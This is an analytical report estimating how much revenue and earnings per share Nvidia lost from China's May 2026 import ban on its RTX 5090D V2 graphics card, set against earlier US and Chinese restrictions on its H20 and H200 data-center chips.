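# What China's May 2026 import ban cost Nvidia in revenue and earnings

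## The ban and the product it stopped

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processors, chips that draw video game images and carry out most of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) computing. On May 15, 2026, Chinese customs added Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090D V2, a gaming graphics card, to its list of banned imports. Nvidia designed the card only for China, to specifications that US export rules permit, so it has no other legal market. The company published its quarterly results five days after the listing.

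The revenue and profit Nvidia lost to the ban are hard to estimate because the company does not publish sales figures for individual cards, and the early press estimates are little help. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* put the card at a "low-single-digit percentage" of quarterly revenue but did not show the unit economics behind that figure. One percent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue was then about $800 million, so reaching even that share would require selling several hundred thousand cards a quarter. Any estimate also has to exclude the effect of older restrictions on the H20 and H200, two Nvidia chips for AI data centers, which had eliminated most of the company's AI business in China before May.

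### From the listing to the results

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, joined President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing late, boarding Air Force One on May 13 while it refuelled in Alaska, after a phone call from the president. Asia Times reported that his inclusion had raised hopes in the market that he might win Beijing's consent to H200 sales. He did not get it, and customs began to block the RTX 5090D V2 on May 15, the day the delegation left.

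Most headlines placed the ban during Huang's visit, but Nagaland Post's *China Bans Nvidia Gaming Chip Hours After Trump’s Visit* placed it after the visit ended. Nobody has established the hour. There is also no evidence that the ban was a response to anything said in the talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told reporters that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls at their meeting.

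Investors learned of the ban from the Financial Times, which had a copy of the customs document and two informed sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The date of that report matters for measuring the ban's effect on Nvidia's share price, but secondary accounts differ. Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026) gave May 19, while Nagaland Post gave Wednesday, which was May 20. The most likely explanation is that the report went online late on May 19 in Europe or America, when it was already Wednesday in Asia.

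Either way, the news was out before American trading opened at 9:30 on May 20. *Nvidia Faces Fresh China Hurdle* (Farhath, 2026) discussed it at 7:35 that morning, New York time. XTB's *China shuts the door on Nvidia. Beijing bets on domestic chips!* (2026) was posted at 10:30, which is four or five hours before the New York open if that time is European. Nvidia released its results that evening, after the close.

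HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, published a second account, which it sourced to Chinese manufacturers of graphics cards. According to Mujtaba's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2*, HKEPC reported that customs had told these manufacturers and their logistics companies that it would issue no import permits for the card, and that the decision caught Nvidia off guard. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* credits HKEPC with breaking the story, so some people in the trade may have known before the Financial Times published. They cannot have known much earlier, since HKEPC's text refers to the US-China talks as already over.

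### What customs did, and what nobody has confirmed

The Financial Times reported an entry on a list of prohibited goods, while HKEPC reported a refusal to grant permits. Both measures have the same effect at the border, but officials can end an unannounced refusal, as they began it, without public notice. A day after Nvidia's results, The Next Web reported that the customs administration had published no notice and that it was unclear whether the measure rested on national security, competition law or procurement policy. Zakomoldina noted in *China blacklisted another Nvidia gaming chip during Huang's visit* that neither customs nor Nvidia answered the Financial Times's questions.

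This secrecy had a recent precedent. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia workstation chip that can also run AI, and to cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) cited people who asked for anonymity because the decision was not public. That order applied to specific companies, while the May 2026 ban applies at the border and so in principle also affects gamers and small workshops.

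The reports identify one newly listed product, although headlines referred to "chips" in the plural. Peddie said explicitly that the ban applied only to this model. According to Zakomoldina's summary, the H20 and H200 were already on the same list, which explains part of the confusion. Nvidia's next card down, the RTX 5080, stayed on sale in China, so Nvidia still earns revenue from gamers who buy that card instead.

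The best evidence against a complete stop came three weeks later at Computex, the Taipei computer fair, where the Chinese card maker Colorful exhibited a new overclocking version of the RTX 5090D V2. Mujtaba (2026) reported in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* that Colorful, when asked about the ban, said no such decision existed and that it was still making and selling the card.

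Colorful had a new model to sell and a strong motive to deny that it was banned. A customs document is better evidence of whether a listing existed than a remark at a trade fair. But Colorful was in a position to know whether sales in China had stopped, and both accounts could be true. The notices that HKEPC described went to importers, card makers and shippers, and there are no reports of shops being ordered to clear their shelves. Card makers may also have held stocks of the processor. Nvidia usually sells the processor, which companies like Colorful build into a finished card, and it remains unclear whether customs was stopping processors, finished cards or both. An estimate of the ban's cost that assumes sales fell to zero on May 15 is therefore an upper limit.

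It is also unclear whether the ban was still in force in late 2026. Global Trade Alert's database entry, *China* (2026), lists the measure as "in force" with no revocation date. But the entry was last updated on May 22, and its start date of May 20 is the day of the news coverage, so it adds little to the press reports. On June 24, *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) still described the card as one that China did not want. No announcement of a repeal has surfaced, but customs never announced the ban either.

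### A gaming card cut to fit US export rules

The RTX 5090D V2 was Nvidia's third attempt to keep a top gaming card on sale in China. In October 2023, Washington barred exports of the RTX 4090 to China, then Nvidia's flagship. Nvidia's next-generation replacement, the RTX 5090D, had the same memory as the global RTX 5090 but reduced AI performance. It sold for a few months before Nvidia stopped shipping it to card makers, as TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Suspends RTX 5090D Shipments in China amid U.S. Export Curbs* (2025) described. No formal sales ban was in place at the time.

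The obstacle was memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its own memory. According to the Taiwanese article *連降規版都不給你用!NVIDIA 全面停止中國 RTX 5090D 顯卡出貨*, the new US rules stopped exports to China of any graphics processor with 1,400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Bandwidth is the width of the memory bus, meaning the number of data lines between processor and memory, multiplied by the speed of each line. Both cards use memory that moves 28 gigabits per second on each line, and eight bits make a byte:

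- RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D: 512 lines × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s
- RTX 5090D V2: 384 lines × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 GB/s

Narrowing the memory bus by a quarter brought the card just under the limit. It also reduced the memory by a quarter, because each memory chip needs its own share of the bus's lines.

| | RTX 5090 (global) | RTX 5090D V2 (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bus | 512-bit | 384-bit |
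| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s |
| Processing cores | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| Rated power | 575 W | 575 W |

The card went on sale in August 2025 at 16,499 yuan, about $2,300 (TweakTown, *NVIDIA launches RTX 5090 D V2 in China for 16,499 yuan*). The cuts made little difference to gamers. In the Russian review *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, Воробьев (2026) tested Inno3D's version of the card and found it about 5% slower than the RTX 5090, and only at high resolutions. He thought they mattered mainly to people running current AI models.

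### Why AI developers bought it

Chinese developers and research labs bought the card anyway, using it to train small language models and for inference, the work of generating answers from a finished model, according to Zakomoldina's summary of Financial Times reporting. They were attracted by Blackwell, the processor design that the card shares with Nvidia's current data-center chips, which US rules keep out of China. JD.com, one of the country's largest retailers, included the RTX 5090D V2 on a page of "AI GPUs" and took the page down after the press noticed it.

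Peddie disputed the card's usefulness for this work, arguing that Nvidia had locked its AI throughput in firmware and cut its memory, which left it unsuitable for serious training or inference. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the job. A language model has to fit in memory. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes 16 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card with memory to spare. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 GB even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it does not fit. Some AI companies were reportedly having cards rebuilt with 48 GB, which would hold it. These buyers were not training frontier models, which would be out of the question on such hardware.

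Price explains much of the rest. In June 2026, after the ban, black-market traders in China were asking about 130,000 yuan for an RTX Pro 6000, Nvidia's 96 GB workstation card, according to Mujtaba. The RTX 5090D V2 launched at about an eighth of that price. The same traders told the Financial Times that customers were increasingly buying gaming processors they could modify for AI work.

The size of Nvidia's loss depends partly on how many buyers were gamers and how many were AI developers, which is unknown. Gamers can buy the RTX 5080 instead, but that card is a poorer substitute for AI developers because it has only 16 GB of memory.

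### The reported motive

Beijing has given no reason for the ban. The Financial Times interpreted it as industrial policy meant to push Nvidia's downgraded products out of China and leave the demand to domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Most later coverage repeated this interpretation. Asia Times quoted a columnist for the Chinese site Kdnet who described the card as a back channel to Blackwell computing power that the authorities had now closed. This fits China's treatment of the RTX Pro 6000D and the H200. Trump said China had declined to buy the H200 because it wanted to develop its own technology.

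The card makers who spoke to HKEPC said the ban would not help Chinese AI chips, because the card's AI performance was already locked and it was no rival to them. They guessed that officials found a deliberately weakened product insulting. Peddie called the ban "strategically incoherent".

Their objection has some merit for large data centers, where nobody would choose this card over a Huawei system. It is less convincing for small buyers, who had found uses for the card regardless of what Nvidia intended. The ban seems to do little for Chinese makers of gaming cards, because the RTX 5080 remains available and, according to Asia Times, is several times faster than the best Chinese alternative. Industrial policy aimed at AI buyers is a more plausible motive, but that is an inference from Beijing's other decisions.

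### How to read Nvidia's results

Nvidia's biggest customers are the companies that build AI data centers, and its processors are among the most expensive parts of those centers. Its sales are therefore a direct measure of what those companies spend on AI, and even investors who don't own Nvidia shares watch them for signs that the spending is speeding up or slowing down. A gaming card made for one country is a small part of those sales.

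Investors compare results with the consensus, the average of analysts' published forecasts. Before the May 20 release, the consensus Farhath cited was revenue of $79.23 billion and earnings per share of $1.78. Earnings per share is profit divided by the number of shares. Analysts usually forecast the "non-GAAP" version, which leaves out items such as gains on investments. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so a change of about $240 million in after-tax profit moves earnings per share by one cent, and a much smaller loss may not change the rounded figure.

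The company also issues guidance, its forecast for the quarter in progress, which often moves the shares more than the results do. On May 20 it forecast revenue of $91 billion, above the analyst consensus of $86.84 billion.

Nvidia's fiscal 2027 runs from late January 2026 to January 2027, and its first three quarters ended on April 26, July 26 and October 25. The May 20 results covered the first quarter, which closed 19 days before customs listed the card, so the ban could affect the guidance but not the reported sales. The ban took effect with 73 of the second quarter's 91 days remaining. If it stayed in force, the third quarter was the first it covered in full.

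## Sales in China that Nvidia had already lost

Nvidia had lost nearly all its AI data-center sales in China before customs listed the RTX 5090D V2. The losses began in April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20. They continued after it eased the restriction, because Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying. Any comparison of Nvidia's Chinese revenue in 2025 and 2026 includes these losses.

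A restricted chip can be sold in China only if the US government licenses the export and the Chinese government admits the chip and lets companies buy it. Either government can block a sale, so several announcements of US approval in 2025 and 2026 produced almost no revenue.

According to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with US regulators on May 20, the US government began requiring export licences for the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading data-center chips, in August 2022. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to the A800 and H800, reduced versions that Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia responded by making the H20, an even weaker data-center chip, for China.

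### The H20 cutoff of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that exporting its H20 chips to China would require a licence. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on April 14 they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had no licence, so shipments stopped at once, although the requirement was not formally a ban.

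The H20 is the best measured example of what a sudden ban costs the company, because Nvidia published the figures. The results release that Nvidia (2025) issued on May 28, 2025 covered the quarter that ended on April 27 and gave four amounts:

- $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the cutoff
- $2.5 billion of further H20 sales that it could not ship that quarter
- a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments
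- about $8.0 billion of H20 sales lost in the following quarter

Nvidia did earn the $4.6 billion. Adding the unshipped $2.5 billion implies that the H20 would have brought in $7.1 billion that quarter without the restriction. Nvidia estimated that it would have sold another $8.0 billion in the following quarter, which assumes some growth. It forecast total revenue of $45.0 billion for that following quarter, so by its own figures the restriction removed about 15% of the revenue it would otherwise have expected.

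Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first 72 days of the quarter, or about $64 million a day. The $2.5 billion it could not ship was due in the last 19 days, or about $130 million a day, twice the earlier rate. One possible reason is that chip shipments often bunch towards the end of a quarter. Chinese customers may also have been stocking up in fear of new controls. Estimating the lost sales from the earlier daily average would have understated them by about half.

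The charge arose because Nvidia had chips and components that it could no longer sell. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the H20 had no market outside China and that the new rule gave no grace period for selling existing stock. Nvidia had also committed to buying more parts from suppliers. In a regulatory filing in April, Nvidia (2025) had warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion. The final charge was $1 billion lower because the company reused some of the materials.

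The charge reduced the quarter's non-GAAP earnings per share from $0.96 to $0.81. It came to about $3.7 billion after tax, or 15 cents for each of Nvidia's 24.6 billion shares. It also cut the gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after product costs, from 71.3% to 61.0%.

The lost sales already include the charge, so adding the two to get the cost of the ban would count the charge twice. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and sells for $100. Nvidia makes $60 if it sells the chip, but loses $40 if it has already made the chip and cannot sell it. The difference is the full $100 sale price, which includes the $40 written off. For chips that Nvidia had not yet made or ordered, it loses only the $60 profit, because it does not spend the $40.

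Nvidia designed the RTX 5090D V2 for Chinese buyers. If it held large stocks of the card's processor on May 15, 2026 and could neither reuse them nor sell them elsewhere, it might also have had to write them off, though on a much smaller scale.

The next quarter's results give a partial check on the $8.0 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the three months to July 2025. According to Prothom Alo's *Nvidia beats quarterly earnings expectations*, H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter. Since they had been $4.6 billion, the chip must have had a small market outside China, worth about $0.6 billion that quarter.

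The $4 billion is the fall in sales from a quarter in which the ban had already reduced them, while the $8.0 billion is the gap between actual sales and what Nvidia believes it would have sold. The second figure is the better measure of what a ban costs, but outsiders cannot verify it. Nvidia's total revenue still rose to $46.7 billion that quarter. Growth elsewhere can hide a multibillion-dollar loss, so a record quarter is poor evidence that a ban cost nothing.

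Nvidia reportedly also lost sales of the RTX 5090D because of the same US restrictions. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* quoted a post on a Chinese trade forum that described Nvidia cancelling undelivered orders. A forum post is weak evidence, and Nvidia published no figure for the loss. If the report was right, Nvidia later recovered at least part of those sales with the RTX 5090D V2.

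### Washington relents and Beijing steps in

The Trump administration reversed itself on the H20 that summer. Nvidia says the first licences were granted in August 2025. They allowed it to ship certain H20 products to certain customers in China, and US officials told the company they expected 15% or more of the revenue in return. The government never published a regulation requiring this.

The sales had not recovered by the quarter to October 2025. Kress reported on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that H20 revenue that quarter was about $50 million, less than 1% of the $7.1 billion the chip would have earned two quarters earlier without the US rule. She said large purchase orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

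Chinese pressure explains much of this. Reuters reported in *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, carried by The Standard, that Beijing had effectively blocked H20 sales from around August, the month the US licences began. Global Trade Alert's *China ban on the purchase of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chips* (2025) lists a reported government move on August 12 to discourage the use of certain foreign AI chips. After US legislators proposed mandatory features for exported chips, Chinese officials also asked publicly whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but acknowledged in its May 2026 filing that the question had discouraged buyers.

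Nobody has published an estimate of what this pressure cost Nvidia. The loss was probably no more than the $7 billion to $8 billion a quarter that the H20 was on course to earn in early 2025. It was likely less, because four months without supply had given customers reason to try Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and the H20 was ageing by then.

In September the pressure spread to the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip, when China's internet regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering it. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below the US limits, so US rules did not block its sale. Bloomberg reported that several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands, but the price and the final order sizes are unknown. Assuming a price of $5,000 to $10,000 per chip, an order of 50,000 would have been worth $250 million to $500 million. Nvidia expected these sales but never made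 them, so their loss does not appear as a fall in its reported revenue.

Global Trade Alert also lists a reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers, dated November 5, 2025. The ban probably cost Nvidia little, because companies had nearly stopped buying the H20 by then.

### The H200: US permission without Chinese permission

The H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, according to Reuters. The US government had blocked sales of the H200 to China, but on December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow them in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. Two legal measures put this into effect in January 2026.

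The first was an export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs US export controls, had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. From January 15 it began to decide case by case, provided that the exporter met conditions including these:

- Exports must not delay orders from customers in the United States.
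- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its users and keep unauthorized parties from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before it leaves.

The testing condition let the government collect the fee as a tariff, because US law allows it to tax imports but not to charge a fee on exports. Nvidia's manufacturing partners make its chips abroad, and the bureau kept its presumption of denial for shipments to China directly from other countries. An H200 bound for China therefore has to enter the United States for testing, and Nvidia has to pay a 25% tariff when it does.

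Trump created that tariff by a proclamation of January 14, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, start-ups and other domestic uses, so in practice the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the country. It also rules out "drawback", the tariff refund that importers can usually claim on goods they re-export, which Nvidia could otherwise have claimed once the chips left for China.

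Nvidia said in its May 20 filing that since February 2026 the US government had granted licences for "small amounts" of H200s to specific customers in China. The company had earned no revenue under those licences and did not know whether China would admit any of the chips. It also warned that it might not be able to pass the tariff on to customers, which would make any sales less profitable than usual.

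Reuters had described larger permissions six days earlier. Its sources said Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to the version Aaj News published as *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The total would be about 750,000 chips, which is not a small amount. The sources may have been describing a ceiling, and Nvidia the quantities in the licences it held. The difference does not affect revenue to that date, because in both accounts Nvidia had delivered nothing.

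The obstacle was on the Chinese side, although Beijing never published its position, which shifted over time. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed the first reports of resistance on January 8. The following week, according to Reuters, customs authorities told their agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter called this "basically a ban for now". Yet Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cites another Reuters report from January that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, with the first to go to three internet companies. The reported agreement had led to no deliveries by mid-May.

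Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing in April that the Chinese government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted their investment to go to domestic industry. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but Reuters' sources also said that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from their government. One source added that changes on the US side had partly triggered the shift, but did not know which changes. Routing the chips through the United States had also raised fears in Beijing of tampering. The US terms may therefore have made a Chinese refusal more likely, but by May 2026 the refusal itself was stopping sales. The day after Nvidia's results, MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported that Beijing had still not formally approved H200 imports.

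Nvidia itself puts more emphasis on Washington's role. In one passage of the filing, it attributes its exclusion from the Chinese data-center market to US export controls, even though it held US licences for the H200 at the time. Elsewhere in the filing, it states more precisely that it could not offer a competitive data-center product that both governments would approve. Nvidia was pressing Washington for looser rules, which may explain why it emphasized the US controls.

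### The losses in order

The table lists the restrictions since April 2025 that stopped a particular product. The amounts measure different things, so they cannot be added up.

| Product | Blocking government | Date | Revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | United States | April 9, 2025 | $2.5 billion unshipped that quarter; about $8.0 billion expected in the next |
| RTX 5090D | United States (reported) | Spring 2025 | Not published |
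| H20 | China | From about August 2025 | Not published; actual sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | China | September 2025 | Planned orders for tens of thousands of chips; value not published |
| H200 | China, despite US licences from February 2026 | From January 2026 | No sales to lose yet; about $20 billion if ten buyers took their full allowance at the reported $27,000 a chip |
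| RTX 5090D V2 | China | May 15, 2026 | Not published |

The $20 billion for the H200 represents potential sales rather than a decline in revenue. Nvidia had no revenue from licensed H200 sales to China before the May 2026 ban, and almost none from the H20 there after the summer of 2025.

### How old losses end up in the bill for the new ban

Nvidia's revenue from China-headquartered customers had already fallen before the May 2026 ban. It was $4.55 billion in the quarter to April 26, 2026, down from $9.66 billion a year earlier, and its share of total revenue fell from 22% to under 6%. Nvidia published these results five days after the ban, but the quarter ended before the ban began, so the $5.1 billion drop is not a measure of what the ban cost.

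The dates alone rule this out, because the quarter ended before the ban began. Nvidia also disclosed where most of the drop came from. It shipped no Hopper data-center products, the family that includes the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter, compared with $4.6 billion a year earlier. That is about 90% of the decline:

| | Quarter to April 27, 2025 | Quarter to April 26, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
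| Revenue from China-headquartered customers | $9.66 billion | $4.55 billion | −$5.11 billion |
| Hopper data-center shipments to China | $4.6 billion | $0 | −$4.6 billion |
| Difference between the two | about $5.1 billion | $4.55 billion | about −$0.5 billion |

The last row is approximate because Nvidia counts the first row by the location of the customer's head office and the second by destination. It still shows that Nvidia's other business with Chinese customers was fairly stable and that the H20 accounts for nearly all of the collapse. The gaming card was on open sale throughout the later quarter, and Nvidia confirmed in the filing that it could still ship gaming and workstation processors to China at the end of that quarter.

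The $8.0 billion H20 figure is too high to use as a guide to the new ban's cost. Nvidia's Edge Computing category, which includes gaming cards, workstations, consoles, robotics and cars, brought in $6.4 billion worldwide in the quarter before the ban. The ban covers one gaming card in one country, so it cannot have cost Nvidia more than the whole category brings in. The ban also doesn't explain why Nvidia left Chinese data-center sales out of its May 20 forecast, since the company had been leaving them out since August 2025.

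Reporters have overstated the scope of a Chinese order about one Nvidia product before. When the Financial Times broke the RTX Pro 6000D story in September 2025, its first version referred to "all" Nvidia AI chips. The newspaper then removed the word, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) had to correct its own summary. An investor who acted on the early version would have priced in the loss of Nvidia's entire Chinese AI business instead of a single workstation chip. The May 2026 headlines about banned "chips" could easily be misread the same way.

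The $4.55 billion that remains after subtracting the Hopper losses is an unreliable upper limit on the sales that the ban could have affected. It includes networking equipment and other products that the ban does not affect, and anything a Chinese company buys for use abroad. It also leaves out some gaming processors that end up in China, because Nvidia sells them to card makers and assigns each sale to the country where the card maker has its head office. A processor sold to Colorful counts as Chinese revenue, while one sold to a Taiwanese company counts as Taiwanese, even if the finished card is sold in Shanghai.

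## Estimating the banned card's sales and profit

Nvidia probably took in $100 million to $500 million a quarter from the RTX 5090D V2 before the ban, or about 0.1% to 0.6% of its revenue. Losing all those sales would reduce earnings by about one cent a share or less. The range comes from narrowing down the revenue categories that contain the card, and from multiplying its price by the number of cards Chinese buyers bought.

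These figures are gross sales, the revenue Nvidia would have received from this card if customs had let it in. Nvidia's actual loss is smaller if it used the same chips in other products or if Chinese buyers chose a different Nvidia card.

### The ceiling in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia reports two revenue categories that could include the card's sales. In the quarter that ended April 26, 2026, Edge Computing brought in $6.37 billion and the Graphics segment $7.07 billion. Both are worldwide totals, so each is only an upper limit on the card's sales. They can't be added together because they largely overlap.

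Nvidia's quarterly filing defines the Graphics segment by product: GeForce processors for gaming and PCs, and RTX processors for workstations. Edge Computing is about $700 million smaller, even though it also includes consoles, robots and cars, probably because Nvidia counts some graphics processors as Data Center revenue when customers install them in data centers. Some Chinese buyers used the RTX 5090D V2 this way, so the Graphics segment is the safer ceiling for the card's sales.

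The card's sales must be far below both totals, which cover every GeForce model in every country. Nvidia does not publish China's share of its gaming sales, so a narrower estimate requires guesses. If China accounted for 25% of Graphics revenue, or $1.77 billion, and this one expensive card made up 10% to 20% of that, its sales would be about $180 million to $350 million a quarter.

### What Nvidia receives for each card

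The card's official price was 16,499 yuan, or about $2,295, but Nvidia receives much less. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 5090 D V2 Launched Officially At 16,499 Yuan* noted that there was no Founders Edition, the version Nvidia sells under its own name. Nvidia's revenue is therefore only what card makers pay it for the processor, and for the memory if Nvidia supplies it.

The shop price also includes China's 13% sales tax, which TechPowerUp noted in its report on leaked prices for this generation of cards. Removing the tax leaves 14,601 yuan. As a rough check, a retailer in Hong Kong, which has no sales tax, listed the card from the equivalent of 15,108 yuan, within 4% of the mainland price before tax.

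The retailer, the distributor and the card maker then take their shares. None of them publishes its margin on this card, so the last two steps below rest on assumptions.

| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Official shop price | $2,295 |
| After removing 13% sales tax | $2,031 |
| After 10% for the retailer and distributor (assumed) | $1,828 |
| After $400 for the card maker's parts, assembly and profit (assumed) | about $1,400 |

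Other reasonable assumptions give figures from $1,100 to $1,700. The figure would be lower still if card makers bought the 24 GB of memory themselves.

Wccftech's *Colorful Lists GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 Ahead Of Launch* reported that Colorful's models started at 20,699 yuan, a quarter above the official price. That premium mostly pays for better cooling, factory overclocking and the card maker's profit, so it does not show that Nvidia charged more for the processor.

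The official price is also a clue to demand. The RTX 5090D had the same official price of 16,499 yuan, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025), but buyers could hardly ever find it at that price. When the V2 launched, many retailers reportedly offered it at the official price. It had three quarters of the memory for the same money, and Chinese buyers don't seem to have rushed to buy it at first.

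### How many cards Chinese buyers took

The most useful public figure on volume comes from the Financial Times, which cited industry insiders as saying that Chinese technology companies had bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation processors to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. Tom's Hardware relayed the report on October 13, 2026, in *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*.

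One million units a year is 250,000 a quarter. At $1,400 each, those would bring in $350 million a quarter if all were RTX 5090D V2s, but the count also includes workstation products and other gaming cards. If half were RTX 5090D V2s, Nvidia's revenue from selling the card to these buyers was $175 million a quarter.

The number could be higher for two reasons. The count covers technology companies, so it presumably leaves out ordinary gamers. And if the year in question ended in early October, about five months of it came after the ban, so any RTX 5090D V2 purchases would have been concentrated in the first seven months. In the most extreme case, companies bought a million of these cards in those seven months, or about 430,000 a quarter, which would have brought Nvidia about $600 million in quarterly revenue.

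Sales of $500 million a quarter would therefore require about 357,000 cards, which is possible only if this model made up most of the AI companies' purchases or a great many gamers also bought it. Sales of $100 million would require about 71,000 cards. Quarterly sales of $200 million to $350 million look most likely because that range is consistent with both methods, but both depend on guesses about the card's share of a larger total.

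### Testing the "low-single-digit percentage"

The Next Web put the card at a low-single-digit percentage of Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Taking that to mean 1% to 3%, it comes to $0.8 billion to $2.4 billion a quarter:

| Share of Nvidia's revenue | Sales per quarter | Share of Edge Computing | Share of Graphics segment | Cards per quarter at $1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.82 billion | 13% | 12% | 583,000 |
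| 2% | $1.63 billion | 26% | 23% | 1.17 million |
| 3% | $2.45 billion | 38% | 35% | 1.75 million |

The upper end is not credible because Chinese customers would have to buy more of this one card in a quarter than the Financial Times counted across all Nvidia gaming and workstation models in a year. The upper end would also exceed the $1.77 billion Nvidia would earn from all its graphics products in China if the country made up a quarter of the segment.

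Nvidia's growth figures also suggest that the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card, brought in less than $2.4 billion a quarter. The card went on sale between the quarter to April 2025 and the quarter to April 2026, and Edge Computing revenue rose by $1.42 billion between those quarters. The comparison is inexact because some of the card's sales replaced those of the RTX 5090D. But Nvidia credited the growth to workstation products and reported that high memory and system prices had slowed demand for consumer PCs.

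One percent is harder to rule out, but reaching it would require several unlikely things to be true at once. Even the extreme case of a million cards in seven months falls short, and gamers would have to buy about 155,000 more cards each quarter to close the gap.

The Next Web's phrase would be reasonable if it described a share of Edge Computing revenue, 1% to 3% of which is $64 million to $191 million. It is not known whether the claim came from such a mix-up.

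### From lost sales to earnings per share

Four numbers turn a loss of sales into a loss of earnings per share:

lost earnings per share = lost revenue × profit margin × (1 − tax rate) ÷ number of shares

Most of the figures for this estimate come from the results release Nvidia (2026) issued on May 20. Nvidia reported a non-GAAP gross margin of 75.0% and 24.39 billion shares, and it forecast a tax rate of 16% to 18% for the year, with a midpoint of 17%.

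As an illustration, take a loss of $500 million a quarter, which is at the top of the likely range:

1. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia loses $375 million of profit before tax.
2. After 17% tax, the loss is $311 million.
3. Divided among 24.39 billion shares, it is about 1.3 cents a share.

Nvidia's non-GAAP earnings that quarter were $1.87 a share, so the loss would be about 0.7% of earnings. The tax rate and share count hardly affect this estimate. Using an 18% tax rate instead of 17% changes the loss by less than 0.02 cents a share.

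The profit margin matters much more. At the Graphics segment's 42% operating margin instead of 75%, the same lost sales cost Nvidia about 0.7 cents a share.

### Which profit margin to use

Unlike gross margin, operating margin subtracts engineering, salaries and other running costs. The right margin for estimating lost profit depends on which of these costs disappear along with the sales.

When customs suddenly stops a card, Nvidia saves the cost of the processors it no longer makes, but it still pays its engineers and has already spent the money to design the chip. Gross margin is therefore the better basis for estimating lost profit in the first few quarters after a ban. Operating margin is better for a longer period, when Nvidia could cut its spending on gaming products to match lower sales. Even then, dropping one card would save little, because the card shares its design with others.

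The 75% gross margin is a company-wide average that mostly reflects data centers, which brought in 92% of revenue. Gaming cards probably have a lower margin. Nvidia does not publish a gross margin for its Graphics segment, but its filing contains enough information to estimate one.

The two segments reported $25.3 billion of costs in total. About $20.3 billion of that was the cost of products, which leaves roughly $5.0 billion of operating expenses. The filing does not split those expenses by segment, but it does split depreciation and amortization, the yearly cost of equipment and other long-lived assets. Graphics accounted for 27% of that. If Graphics also accounted for 27% of operating expenses, its share was about $1.35 billion. Adding that to the segment's operating profit of $2.94 billion gives $4.29 billion, or 61% of its revenue.

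So a gross margin of about 60% is a better guess for this card than either published figure. A flagship may earn more than the segment's average, which is a reason to keep 75% as an upper limit. The table repeats the calculation for a low and a high case:

| Case | Lost sales per quarter | At 42% operating margin | At 60% estimated gross margin | At 75% company gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
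| Low | $100 million | 0.1 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Illustrative | $500 million | 0.7 cents | 1.0 cents | 1.3 cents |
| High | $800 million | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents | 2.0 cents |

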